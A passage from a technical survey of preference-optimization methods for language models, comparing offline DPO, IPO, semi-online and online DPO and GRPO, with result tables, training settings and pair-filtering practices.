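| DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| ε-DPO | 35.6 | 17.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 |

IPO scores lower than DPO in all four columns, though only slightly on Arena-Hard with Mistral. A policy that stays close to the reference avoids the decline at large divergences, but it may not reach the peak.

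### Fixed data and fresh samples

Sampling new responses from the current policy can supply the missing comparisons. In the one-dimensional example, training on "No over Never" leaves Yes with 75% of the probability. A fixed dataset never corrects this, but if training draws new responses from the current policy, most of them will be Yes, and a labeler can then mark No as better.

Up to 2024, most comparisons of the two approaches tested DPO on fixed data against PPO or another online method. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* cites several that favoured online training, especially when the best responses had low probability under the starting model. But DPO on fixed data and PPO differ in the algorithm as well as in the source of the responses.

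In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and varied how often they gave the latest weights to the model that generates the training responses. In offline training they never updated this model, so all responses came from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average score of a group.

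One set of experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers. The other used 1,000 user requests, with a scoring model to rank the responses. The AlpacaEval 2 columns show length-adjusted win rates from two different GPT-4 judges.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, one judge | AlpacaEval 2, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
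| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58–59 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58–59 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Using fresh responses made a large difference, much larger than the choice between DPO and GRPO. On the mathematics problems, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well, within the margin of error, as fully online training, which refreshes them after every update. Refreshing less often makes training more efficient because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

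These results help explain the gains from Direct Nash Optimization, which combined new samples with a game-like objective. Lanchantin and colleagues got a large improvement from new samples without such an objective.

The comparison still favours online training in two ways. First, online training gets a new label for each new response, which costs little with an automatic scorer but a lot with human raters. Second, offline DPO trained for up to 1,500 updates on responses to the same 1,000 requests, which makes over-optimisation likely. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on held-out prompts, which should have limited the harm from over-optimisation.

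Sampling the pairs from the model once, before training, is not enough to prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used such pairs, and the model's refusal rate still fell sharply.

### Common settings and filters

Offline DPO became a standard choice for open models. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* lists Llama 3 and OLMo among the large projects that adopted it in 2024. Nvidia's Nemotron-4, also from 2024, added a constraint based on the difference in reward between the two responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) objects that Nvidia gave no theoretical reason for the constraint and that it can't be used in online training. By 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods for training language models on preferences or checkable rewards.

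Training settings vary more than the loss does. Lee and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.01 to 0.5; the original default was 0.1. The Reddit sweep and the Gate-DPO tests both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the sweep made one pass over the data and the tests made five or six. A published value of τ therefore means little without the learning rate and the number of updates.

Each pair in these datasets has only one label, so contradictory labels are hard to filter out. Contradictions can still arise between prompts. For example, a short refusal may be preferred for an unsafe request but rejected for a harmless one. Razin and colleagues show that a response is displaced more when it is also the rejected response for other prompts. Both refusal labels are correct, so deleting either one would be a mistake.

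Near-ties are easier to remove if a model scores the responses. For general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For mathematics, they paired a correct response with an incorrect one and skipped prompts where the attempts were all right or all wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* instead keeps pairs with a small margin and trains on them with a separate method, ComPO.

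Two responses with very different scores may still not differ in the way that matters for displacement, which the CHES score measures. Selecting pairs with wide margins also makes the labels more one-sided, because it removes the near-ties on which a second rater would most often disagree. Without such disagreement, DPO has no finite solution.
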